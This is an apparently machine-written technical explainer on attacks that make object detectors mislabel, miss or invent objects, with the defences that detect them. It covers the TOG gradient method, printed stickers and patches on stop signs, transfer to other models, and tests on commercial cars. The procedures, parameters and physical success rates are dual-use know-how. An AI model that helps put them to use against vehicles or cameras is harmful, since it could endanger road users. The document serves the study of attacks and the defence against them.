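# Detecting miscategorisation, hiding and appearing attacks on object detectors

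## What an object detector reports and the three ways to corrupt it

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds and labels the objects in an image. For each object it finds, it returns a rectangle around the object (the bounding box, or box), a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots use these outputs to decide what to do.

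An attacker who alters the image, or an object in front of the camera, can corrupt the object detector's list of objects in three ways. A miscategorisation attack makes the detector give a real object the wrong label. A hiding attack makes it miss a real object. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Researchers have proposed attack detectors, which are separate checks for whether someone has manipulated an image, a region of an image or a video. Which attacks a check can catch depends on the traces they leave, and those traces depend on how the object detector produces its list.

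### From pixels to boxes

Object detectors come in two main designs. In a two-stage model, one part of the network picks out areas that probably contain an object and another part classifies them. A one-stage model does both at once.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard two-stage model. A stack of convolutional layers turns the image into a coarse grid of features, each summarising the pixels around one position. A small network slides over this grid and considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every position, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it computes a correction to the coordinates and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the location is to contain an object of any class. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. Many of the resulting boxes cover the same thing, so the model removes near-duplicates,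 which leaves about 2,000, and passes on those with the highest objectness, typically up to 300, as region proposals. The second stage uses the features inside each proposal to assign a known class or "background", and adjusts the box again.

Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership in a set of object classes, as opposed to background. Something that belongs to none of the training classes may well score as background, so "any object at all" is slightly too broad.

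YOLO, the best-known one-stage model, skips the region proposals. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and made each cell responsible for objects whose centre falls inside it. Each cell predicts two boxes, so the network outputs 98 boxes whatever the image contains. Each box has a confidence value, which combines the probability that the box holds an object with how well the box should fit it. Fit is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each cell also outputs a probability for every class, assuming an object is present. Multiplying a box's confidence by its cell's probability for a class, such as "car", gives the box's score for that class.

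Later models produce far more candidates, but the final steps are much the same. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate as a box, an objectness score C and a list of class probabilities p. The candidate's score is C times the largest p. For example, a candidate around a pedestrian with an objectness score of 0.90 and a probability of 0.80 for "pedestrian" scores 0.72. The detector keeps this candidate if the operator has set the confidence threshold at 0.5 but discards it if the threshold is 0.75, so it can miss a pedestrian even without an attack.

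Several surviving candidates usually surround the same object, and most models remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides this into four steps: dropping the candidates with low confidence, sorting the rest by score, computing the IoU of every pair, and deleting the boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one. In the paper's set-up, YOLOv5, a later member of the YOLO family, could output up to 25,200 candidates for one image, so the great majority of them never reach the user.

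The newest models can do without this last step. Transformer-based detectors, beginning with DETR, learn to make one prediction per object, so there are no duplicates to remove. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) brought a similar one-to-one output to the current YOLO generation in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, though they note that most convolutional models still rely on non-maximum suppression. For attack detection, this change matters less than the absence of region proposals in one-stage models. The output is still a list of boxes, labels and scores, but a check that reads region proposals works on Faster R-CNN and cannot be used on YOLO, which does not produce them.

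### Perturbations, digital and physical

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or a physical object, computed to cause a chosen error. Mud on a road sign can also produce a wrong label, but it isn't an adversarial perturbation because nobody designed it to cause that error. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples formally using two classifiers, the model and a human observer. An altered input x* is an adversarial example of the original x if the model's answer changes, the human's answer does not, and the distance between x and x* in the human's perception is below a small limit δ.

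In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixel values that reach the model. Researchers usually cap the size of the edit, measured by a norm: the largest change to any pixel (L∞), the Euclidean distance between the original and edited images (L2), or the number of pixels changed (L0). *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which people would have trouble noticing.

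In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene before the camera captures it. The usual tool is the adversarial patch, a perturbation confined to one area but strong enough there to be printed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also list stickers, printed clothing, projected light and, in two cases, acoustic attacks. Their formal definition fits patches poorly, because a driver notices a bright printed square on a stop sign even though they still read it as a stop sign. In every attack here, the model and a human disagree about what is in the scene, so that part of the definition still holds.

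How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) uses the three common levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, parameter values, training procedure and training data. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this, for example the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only send in images and see the outputs. Black-box attackers often compute the perturbation on a model of their own, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the victim. Winter and colleagues found that image-wide digital attacks transfer poorly to recent transformer-based object detectors such as DINO, so the attacker's level of knowledge matters a lot for those detectors.

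In a paper on attack detection, "white-box" may mean only that the attacker knows the object detector, which leaves open whether the attacker also knows the attack detector. An attack built with knowledge of the attack detector, and designed to evade it as well as fool the object detector, is called an adaptive attack and is a much harder test of the attack detector.

### The three attacks as differences between two lists

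Without confidence scores, a detector's output is a set of pairs, {(b₁, c₁), …, (bₙ, cₙ)}, where b is a box and c is its label. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this notation to define the three attacks by how they change the set. A miscategorisation attack changes an object's label from c to a different label c′. A hiding attack removes a pair (b, c) from the set. An appearing attack adds a pair that was not in the original set.

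Take a road scene with a stop sign, a car and a pedestrian.

| Case | What the object detector reports |
|---|---|
| True scene | {(b₁, stop sign), (b₂, car), (b₃, pedestrian)} |
| Miscategorisation | {(b₁, **speed limit sign**), (b₂, car), (b₃, pedestrian)} |
| Hiding | {(b₁, stop sign), (b₂, car)} |
| Appearing | {(b₁, stop sign), (b₂, car), (b₃, pedestrian), **(b₄, car)**} |

In the miscategorisation row, the box around the sign has not moved and its objectness score is still high. Only the class probabilities have shifted, from "stop sign" to "speed limit sign", so a vehicle that relies on the list drives through the junction without stopping.

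In the hiding row, the pedestrian is still in the picture, and the model may still produce the candidate that scored 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. But if the attack lowers that candidate's objectness to 0.40, its score falls to 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the threshold of 0.5 removes it. An attacker can also hide an object by making the model classify its region as background. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes both ways an object can disappear.

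An appearing attack raises the scores of candidates on an empty road, which should be close to zero, above the threshold. The vehicle may then brake hard for a car that does not exist.

The attack can leave the rest of the list unchanged. Chow and colleagues perturbed two photographs so that the object detector labelled the stop sign in each an umbrella but still correctly reported the person in one and the car in the other.

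Read literally, the set definitions would count one changed label as all three attacks. If the stop sign becomes a speed limit sign, then (b₁, stop sign) is missing from the attacked set, which satisfies the definition of hiding, and (b₁, speed limit sign) is new, which satisfies the definition of appearing. To separate the attacks, one has to match boxes first and then compare labels, as Chow and colleagues do when they count successes. They treat two boxes as the same object if their IoU reaches a set threshold. An object counts as mislabelled if a matching box exists and carries the label that the attacker chose, and as hidden if no box matches it, whatever the label. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) makes the same distinction from the attacker's side, where mislabelling changes the class but keeps the box, and vanishing removes both.

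Their count for appearing attacks is cruder. It records a success whenever the object detector reports more boxes on the attacked image than on the clean one, so it misses an attack that adds a false car and hides a real pedestrian, which leaves the total at three. It also compares against the object detector's output on the clean image, which is not always correct. That is sensible for measuring an attack, because an object detector that already missed the pedestrian on the clean image was not fooled by the attack, but for a vehicle on the road the true scene is what matters.

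The literature has not settled on names. The main variants are these:

| Source | Wrong label | Missing object | Extra object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | miscategorisation | hiding | appearing |
| Yin and colleagues | misclassification | hiding | appearing |
| Chow and colleagues | mislabelling | vanishing | fabrication |
| Winter and colleagues | mislabelling | vanishing | fabrication |
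| Chen and colleagues | mis-classifying | hiding | appearing |

Some papers call hiding attacks "disappearance" or "evasion" attacks and appearing attacks "creation" attacks. "Evasion" is ambiguous because the wider security literature uses it for any attack on a trained model, including all three types here.

A few attacks don't fit neatly into these three categories. Mis-locating attacks shift the box and keep the label. If the shift is small, the box still matches the true one, so the comparison doesn't change. A large shift counts as a hidden object in one place and an invented object in another. Latency attacks aim to slow the system down. Chen and colleagues flooded non-maximum suppression with more than 20,000 ghost candidates on most images, which made processing roughly ten times slower. Untargeted attacks aim for any error and may produce wrong labels, hidden objects and invented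 objects in the same image.

### What each attack leaves behind

A miscategorisation attack makes the detector give a real object the wrong label. That label can clash with the surroundings, as when the detector reports a speed limit sign at a junction, next to a stop line and a street nameplate, where speed limit signs rarely stand. It can also clash with the object's shape or, in video, its movement. Chow and colleagues describe the unchanged boxes in their mislabelling attack as camouflage, because a check that only counted or located objects would miss the attack. All the evidence is in the label, so an attack detector needs something to compare the label with.

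A hiding attack leaves no trace in the final output. The list {(stop sign), (car)} is exactly what an unattacked object detector returns for a street without a pedestrian. An attack detector that reads only this list has to infer the missing pedestrian from the remaining objects, which is hard because most scenes are plausible with or without one. Earlier stages of the model may still contain traces. In a two-stage model, the region proposal around the pedestrian can survive with the label "background", and a check with access to the model's internals can test whether that region really resembles background. Li and colleagues use this approach.

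A check that examines region proposals one by one works only if those proposals exist. Li and colleagues set aside attacks on the first stage on the mistaken premise that none existed. In the same year, Chow and colleagues analyse an attack called Robust Adversarial Perturbation, which targets the region proposals directly. It lowers their objectness scores so that the first stage stops returning objects, and it distorts the coordinates of any proposals that remain. If no proposal covers the pedestrian, the check has nothing to examine, although the pixels and any patch the attacker used are still in the image.

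An appearing attack adds an entry for an object that doesn't exist. This is the easiest trace for a defender to check, because the entry gives a location and a class. If the list includes a car at b₄, a defender can examine that spot with a second sensor, or check whether the supposed car persists and changes size plausibly as the camera approaches. The false object may still fit its surroundings, as a car on a road does.

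The usual accuracy measures for object detectors show the same asymmetry. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that are reported. As Chow and colleagues observe, hiding lowers recall, while appearing and mislabelling lower precision. Someone checking the report could in principle find the wrong entries, but would need another source of information about the scene to notice the missing objects.

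### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Nearly every attack detector computes a number for its input, compares it with a threshold and raises an alarm if the number lies on the wrong side. Li and colleagues compute an error for each region and flag the region when the error is too high. Yin and colleagues compute a consistency score for the whole image and flag the image when the score is too low. Whether high or low values raise the alarm is a convention, but the choice between scoring regions and scoring whole images matters a great deal, as the arithmetic below will show.

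Two rates describe an attack detector's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both rates.

Suppose an attack detector gives three attacked images suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean images scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the three clean images. With a threshold of 0.8, it catches only one attack but flags no clean images. The right choice depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

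To compare methods without choosing a threshold, papers report the ROC-AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. The example has nine pairs of one attacked and one clean image. The attacked image has the higher score in seven of them, so the ROC-AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

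A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee good recall at a usable threshold, because the average includes thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked inputs both follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for a ROC-AUC of 0.95. The attack detector's recall is then about 75% at a false positive rate of 5%, 50% at 1%, and about 22% at 0.1%. Real score distributions have other shapes, so the figures could be better or worse, and readers can't tell which from the ROC-AUC alone.

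A false positive rate of 0.1% may seem needlessly strict. For a check that works region by region it is not strict enough. Faster R-CNN passes up to 300 region proposals per image to its second stage, and a single flagged region is enough to raise an alarm for the image. If the regions were independent, the chance that all 300 in a clean image pass would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is 0.741. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

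1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

About 26% of clean images would raise an alarm. If the false positive rate were 1% per region, which would look good in a results table, 95% of clean images would raise one. Reducing the rate per image to 1% would require a rate per region of about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

Attacks are also rare. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and the check detects every attack, a 26% false alarm rate produces about 2,600 false alarms for each correct one, and an operator would soon switch the system off.

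The share of clean images that are falsely flagged depends on how many regions are checked, and so on where in the pipeline the check runs. With the same 0.1% false alarm rate per box, checking the 98 boxes of the original YOLO flags 9% of clean images, while checking only the three boxes in the road scene's final list flags 0.3%. But a hidden object is missing from the final list, and a defender who looks for it among the region proposals gets more false alarms because there are more regions to check.

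The 26% figure assumes that the regions are independent, but they are not. Ren and colleagues say that some region proposals "highly overlap", and they delete a box as a duplicate only if its IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.7. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 18 pixels to the side, share 82 of the 118 columns they cover together. Their IoU is 0.69, so both stay, although more than four fifths of each box shows the same pixels. Boxes that do not touch can also share information, because each position on the feature grid draws on an area of the image about 170 to 230 pixels across in the networks that Ren and colleagues used. If an oddly painted van sets off the check in one region, it will probably do so in the neighbouring ones too.

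False alarms therefore cluster, so the same total falls on fewer images. If the 300 regions behaved like 30 independent groups, with every region in a group giving the same result, 3% of clean images would raise an alarm instead of 26%. If all 300 always agreed, the figure would be 0.1%. If no two false alarms ever fell in the same image, it would be 30%. Overlap pushes the true value below 26%, but how far depends on the images and the model, so it can't be calculated from the rate per region alone. Measuring it requires running the attack detector on clean images and counting how many raise an alarm.

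Several overlapping region proposals usually cover the attacked object, which gives the check several chances to detect the attack. But these proposals show nearly the same pixels, so a check that misses the attack in one is likely to miss it in the others.

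## How the attacks are made in image files and on physical objects

All three attacks work by changing a candidate box's objectness score and the probability of a class. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how much a score would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is the set of these rates of change for every pixel. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image.

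### The scores that each attack changes

In a miscategorisation attack, the attacker picks a wrong class and raises its probability at the box around a real object until it exceeds that of the true class. Objectness must stay high. If a stop sign has an objectness score of 0.95 and the attack raises "speed limit sign" from 0.05 to 0.85, the candidate scores 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 and the detector reports the sign with the wrong label. If the same perturbation also lowers objectness to 0.50, the score is only 0.43, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the attack accidentally hides the sign.

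To hide an object deliberately, the attacker lowers objectness, the probability of the true class, or both, until the candidate falls below the threshold, as happened to the pedestrian in the road scene. But several candidates usually cover the same object, and the detector still reports it if any one of them stays above the threshold. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore always targeted the strongest candidate. The detector they attacked, YOLO v2, divides the image into 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805 boxes in total. The attack finds the highest "stop sign" probability among these boxes, lowers it, and repeats this until the highest is below the threshold.

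An appearing attack must raise both a box's confidence and its class probability where there is no object. Eykholt and colleagues did this in two stages, first raising a box's confidence to 0.2 and then raising the probability of "stop sign" in that box. Their YOLO v2 detector kept any box for which the product of the two was at least 0.1, so a confidence of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5 were enough. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have discarded the same box. A lower threshold makes appearing attacks easier and hiding attacks harder, so success rates from papers with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

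### Ten small steps under a pixel limit

Chow and colleagues showed that one procedure, Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), can produce all three attacks in image files. During training, software compares the model's output with the correct list for each image and computes a loss, a measure of error with separate parts for objectness, box position and class. TOG computes this loss against a false list written by the attacker, then changes the image to lower the loss, which brings the model's output closer to the false list.

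A single step looks like this:

x′ₜ₊₁ = clip[ x′ₜ − α · sign(∇L(x′ₜ, O*)) ]

Here x′ₜ is the image after t steps, O* is the false list, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, α. If a pixel has moved more than 0.031 from its original value, the clip function then moves it back to that limit. Suppose α is 0.008 and a pixel starts at 0.500. If the slope keeps the same sign, the pixel goes to 0.492, 0.484 and 0.476, and from the fourth step on it stays at 0.469. TOG runs ten steps, which took 0.4 to 1.7 seconds per image on the graphics card Chow and colleagues used.

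The TOG attacks differ only in the false list of detections, the direction of the step and the parts of the loss they use. For hiding, the false list is empty and TOG uses only the objectness part of the loss, so each step lowers the objectness of the candidates. For appearing, TOG keeps the empty list but reverses the step, which raises objectness across the image. For miscategorisation, the false list contains the original boxes with new labels, and TOG uses the full loss so that the boxes stay in place while the labels change.

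Each of these attacks removed almost all of an undefended model's accuracy on the roughly 5,000 test photographs of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled images. Chow and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all classes. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 83.4% to 0.3% under both the hiding and the appearing attack, and to about 3% under miscategorisation. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 67.4% to between 0.1% and 2.1%, depending on the attack.

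A low mAP shows that the output is wrong but not in what way, so Chow and colleagues also counted how many objects were given the intended label. They tried two targets for each object: the wrong class with the highest score on the clean image, and the one with the lowest. In one photograph, the detector labelled a person as a dog with the first target and as an aeroplane with the second. With the lowest-scoring class as the target, nearly all objects were given a wrong label, but fewer than 80% were given the intended one. It is therefore easier to cause any wrong label than a particular one, and easier to cause a particular label if the model was already close to giving it.

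TOG's hiding and appearing attacks are imprecise. The hiding attack removes every object in the image, and the appearing attack scatters many false boxes without controlling their class or position. An attacker who wants one false car on one stretch of road needs an objective more like that of Eykholt and colleagues, which specifies the class. But both TOG attacks also come in a universal form, in which the attacker computes one perturbation in advance and adds it to any image that goes into the model.

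### What a printed attack has to survive

Digital perturbations are fragile, and even a change as mild as resizing the image can weaken them. Chow and colleagues computed an untargeted version of TOG for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels, which brought the detector's mAP down to 0.6%. When they shrank the attacked images to 352 by 352 pixels, the mAP recovered to 25%, which was still a serious failure.

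A printed pattern changes more before it reaches the detector than one added to an image file. At a distance, it shrinks to a few pixels and loses fine detail. A camera at an angle records it skewed, sunlight and shade change its brightness, and printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. A physical attacker also cannot control the pixels around the object. Physical attacks therefore drop the limit of 0.031 and use patches. Eykholt and colleagues added penalties for colours that print badly and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because their early patterns came out speckled and stopped working at a distance.

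The most important addition is to optimise over many simulated views at once, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted it from image classifiers to Faster R-CNN. In each round they pasted the altered sign into different background photographs at random sizes and rotations, and computed the loss on all of them. The quantity to minimise was

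average over views of L(view, target class) + c · (distance from the real sign)²

The first term rewards a pattern that works well on average, even if it is not the best for any single view. The second keeps the sign looking like a stop sign, and c sets the balance between them. A small c gives a stronger and more conspicuous pattern. Faster R-CNN was also difficult to attack because several region proposals cover the same sign, and the attack has to change the class in all of them. The step that removes duplicate proposals also has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran it normally in each round and treated the surviving proposals as fixed. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

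Chen and colleagues photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. Faster R-CNN labelled the stronger "person" sign a person in 13 of the 15 photographs. It labelled the sign meant to pass for a sports ball as a sports ball in only six, and as a cake in another eight. Both signs failed at 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not having simulated the distortion from viewing a sign at an angle. The weaker, less conspicuous versions did much worse, and the "person" version was labelled a person in only two of 15 photographs.

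In a more revealing test, they put an ordinary stop sign next to an altered one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 8 to 24 km/h, filming through the windscreen. Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame. In 405 frames of the sign altered to look like a person to the detector, it reported a person 190 times, a stop sign once and nothing 214 times. It did not detect the "sports ball" sign as any object in 284 of 445 frames. A third sign, meant to cause an error of any kind, went undetected in 361 of 367 frames.

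ShapeShifter was designed as a miscategorisation attack and is usually described as one, but in road tests it hid the sign more often than it changed the sign's label. A check for attacks that compares labels with their surroundings has no label to compare in frames where the detector misses the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues set out to hide stop signs from detectors. They tested a poster that covers the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming for several seconds from about 9 metres away until the sign left the picture. They computed both patterns using YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to make the patterns. The table gives the share of frames in which the model detected no stop sign.

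| Object detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The Faster R-CNN figures probably overstate how well the attack works. That version of the model reported an object only when its confidence was 80% or more, so a modest drop in confidence was enough to make it miss the sign. The results also lack the control used in ShapeShifter, an unaltered sign filmed in the same way.

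For their appearing attack, Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, with the camera never more than 3 metres away. They call these results preliminary and say that they spent far less time on this attack than on hiding.

### Hiding from far away, appearing from close up

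*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) developed both attacks to a similar standard, so the two can be compared. Its hiding attack covers 20% to 25% of a stop sign with stickers. Like other hiding attacks, it lowers the box confidence and the probability of "stop sign". It is also designed to make the model's internal features for the altered sign as different as possible from those for a clean one. The reasoning is that if the features are disturbed early in the network, the sign cannot be detected at the output. This addition raised the success rate against YOLOv3 from 53% to 60% of frames. Simulating the sign against realistic backgrounds, at a roadside and on a pole, raised it more, from 31% to 53%.

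Their appearing attack is a poster 60 centimetres square that does not look like a stop sign to a person. They optimise the poster to raise the box confidence and the probability of the chosen class wherever it is in the frame, and to lower the probabilities of the other classes. The poster combines a long-range pattern that uses the whole surface with a short-range pattern in the centre.

Zhao and colleagues filmed both attacks at distances of 5 to 25 metres and at angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, in sun and under cloud, and counted the frames in which YOLOv3 made the intended mistake. Hiding worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It also worked better from the side, in 83% of frames at 60 degrees compared with 60% straight on. When they repeated the test with a clean sign, YOLOv3's detection rate declined little with angle, so the stickers caused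 most of the misses at steep angles.

The appearing attack showed the opposite pattern. On a cloudy day, it succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, whatever the angle. At 10 to 15 metres, its success rate was still above 70% at angles up to 45 degrees. In bright sun, it worked well up to 15 metres, but its success rate fell quickly beyond that. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to reflections.

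Hiding attacks are harder at close range and appearing attacks are easier, because a nearby object fills more pixels and gives the model more evidence. A hiding attack has to suppress that additional evidence of the real sign. In an appearing attack, the evidence comes from the attacker's own pattern, which is clearest in a sharp frontal view.

Zhao and colleagues argue that each attack works best at the distances where it can do harm. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road, so if the model first detects a stop sign at 10 metres, the car cannot stop in time. A false stop sign at 10 metres can cause an emergency stop. They also filmed from a moving car at 6 and 30 km/h, on a straight road and while turning at a crossroads. Success rates were 60% to 75% for hiding and 63% to 81% for appearing, and were not clearly lower at the higher speed.

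There is some independent support for the finding that hiding attacks usually work better at longer distances, though the design of the adversarial pattern can reverse this. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt the attack and found that it hid the sign in at least 99% of frames beyond 15 metres, but in 57% at 5 to 10 metres. For the attack of Eykholt and colleagues, the rate fell from 100% at 25 to 30 metres to 10% at 5 to 10 metres. In contrast, a third hiding attack, published by Jia and colleagues in 2022, worked best within 5 metres and almost never worked at 15 to 20 metres.

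### Perturbing something other than the victim

All the physical attacks described so far put the pattern on the victim, or at the spot where the false object should appear. The pattern doesn't have to be in either place, because an object detector uses a wide area of the image to score each box. Zhao and colleagues noticed this while testing their stickers outdoors. The stickers hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole, but in only 53% when it stood on one, because the pole's pixels helped the model to find the sign. If surroundings can raise a box's score, an attacker can also use them to lower it.

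*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* deliberately uses this. The attack changes the pixels of one object to hide or mislabel another that does not overlap it, and it succeeded to some degree against all five detectors tested. "Intent obfuscating" refers to the attacker's deniability, since someone who examines the victim object finds nothing wrong with it. Chow and colleagues describe a related digital attack called DPatch, in which a patch of about 40 by 40 pixels makes the model report false objects, either at the patch or elsewhere in the image.

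Inspecting only the pixels inside a suspicious box can miss both attacks, because the tampering may be far from the box, in a region that the object detector labelled correctly.

### Models the attacker has not seen

Most of the success rates above are white-box results. Against unseen models the figures are lower and much less predictable.

A digital attack computed on one detector may not work on another, even if the two share parts of their design. Chow and colleagues computed untargeted TOG perturbations on Faster R-CNN and tested them on SSD300, a one-stage object detector built on the same feature-extracting network. SSD300's mAP fell only from 76.1% to 75.8%. Perturbations computed on SSD512, a higher-resolution version of SSD300, had more effect on Faster R-CNN, cutting its mAP from 67.4% to 36.0%. Even when an attack transfers, the type of error may change. One perturbation designed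 to make SSD300 mislabel objects made SSD512 detect extra objects instead.

Printed attacks vary just as much in how well they work on other models. Chen and colleagues ran their 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign through other models and counted how often each still found a stop sign. One model found it in all 15 photographs, three found it in 11 to 14, and three found it in 4 or fewer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, hiding patterns computed on Faster R-CNN worked on unseen models in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while most of those computed on YOLOv3 worked in less than 20%. Their appearing attack transferred better. Against Mask R-CNN, a two-stage model, the YOLOv3 patterns hid the sign in 9% of outdoor frames but produced a false one in 56%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes real ones hard to hide and false ones easy to create.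 If they are right, tuning a model to miss fewer signs makes it more vulnerable to appearing attacks.

Recent work tries to make patches transfer reliably between detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, train one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and adjust the weight given to each model during training so that neither dominates. The patch then depends less on the quirks of a single model. They tested it on SSD, which they had not used in training. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, SSD's mAP was 56.9% with a plain grey patch, 37.5% with an older adversarial patch and 32.1% with the new one.

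The grey patch is a useful control because covering part of an object with any patch lowers accuracy somewhat. The rest of the evidence is weaker. SSD is the only unseen model, and all three models are at least five years old. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patch and photographed it indoors and outdoors, but they show only example pictures and give no success rates.

mAP can also overstate how well a patch hides people. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which mAP falls almost to zero although the model still detects every person. The patch has broken one large box into several small ones, or shrunk it to the person's upper body. None of these boxes overlaps the true one enough to count as a match, so the person is scored as missed, even though a car would still brake for a box around their head and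 shoulders.

Cao and colleagues count a pedestrian as hidden only if no reported box touches them. Their patch attack, P³A, uses a single surrogate model and lowers objectness, class probability and overlap with the true box together. By this count, it succeeded on up to 52% of images with models it had not used in training. The researchers added the patches to the image files.

Their measure applies a strict test to each pedestrian, but it counts an image as a success if even one pedestrian is hidden. If a street scene contains five people and the detector has an independent 14% chance of missing each one, it will miss at least one person in 53% of such images. A success rate of 52% per image can therefore occur even when the chance of hiding any particular person is fairly low.

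Evidence on how well attacks transfer to newer designs is mixed. Winter and colleagues found that image-wide digital attacks transferred poorly to transformers. Wang and colleagues printed three hiding attacks and tested them on six models that had not been used to compute them, including YOLOv8 and the transformer-based DETR and YOLOS. Averaged over all six models, the attacks hid the stop sign in 36% to 43% of frames, but these averages don't show how the transformers did on their own.

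### Hiding attacks on commercial cars

An attacker who targets a car on sale today does not have its software. Wang and colleagues tested how well published attacks work under those conditions. They borrowed or rented four cars of model year 2023 or 2024 that display the traffic signs they recognise. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without saying which four they used. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both.

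Wang and colleagues tested the hiding attacks of Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues. None of these teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and computed each one on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign, driving past the sign three times for each combination at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park in good light. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

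Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three attempts, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unseen models. Both successful attacks were against the same car's stop sign function, and neither could hide a speed limit sign from that car.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 40% of the time still has about a one in five chance of failing every run, so some of the 28 combinations may not be harmless. But all 84 of their runs failed, so as a group they can't be working nearly as often as the original papers suggest.

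Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the spot, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

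For a car with such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single lapse is enough to store the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let fᵢ be the chance that the attack works on stretch i. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are:

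hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five stretches, hiding, which must work on all of them, succeeds in 3.1% of approaches, while appearing, which needs only one, succeeds in 96.9%. Wang and colleagues prove that hiding can never be easier than appearing when both have the same chance on each stretch, because an attack that works on every stretch has also worked on at least one.

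The size of the gap depends on whether success on one stretch is independent of success on the others, which is doubtful when the printed pattern stays the same throughout. If an attack that works on the first stretch always works on the rest, both figures are 50% and there is no gap. The true gap lies between these extremes. In practice, the chances of success also differ between stretches, as the distance results of Zhao and colleagues show.

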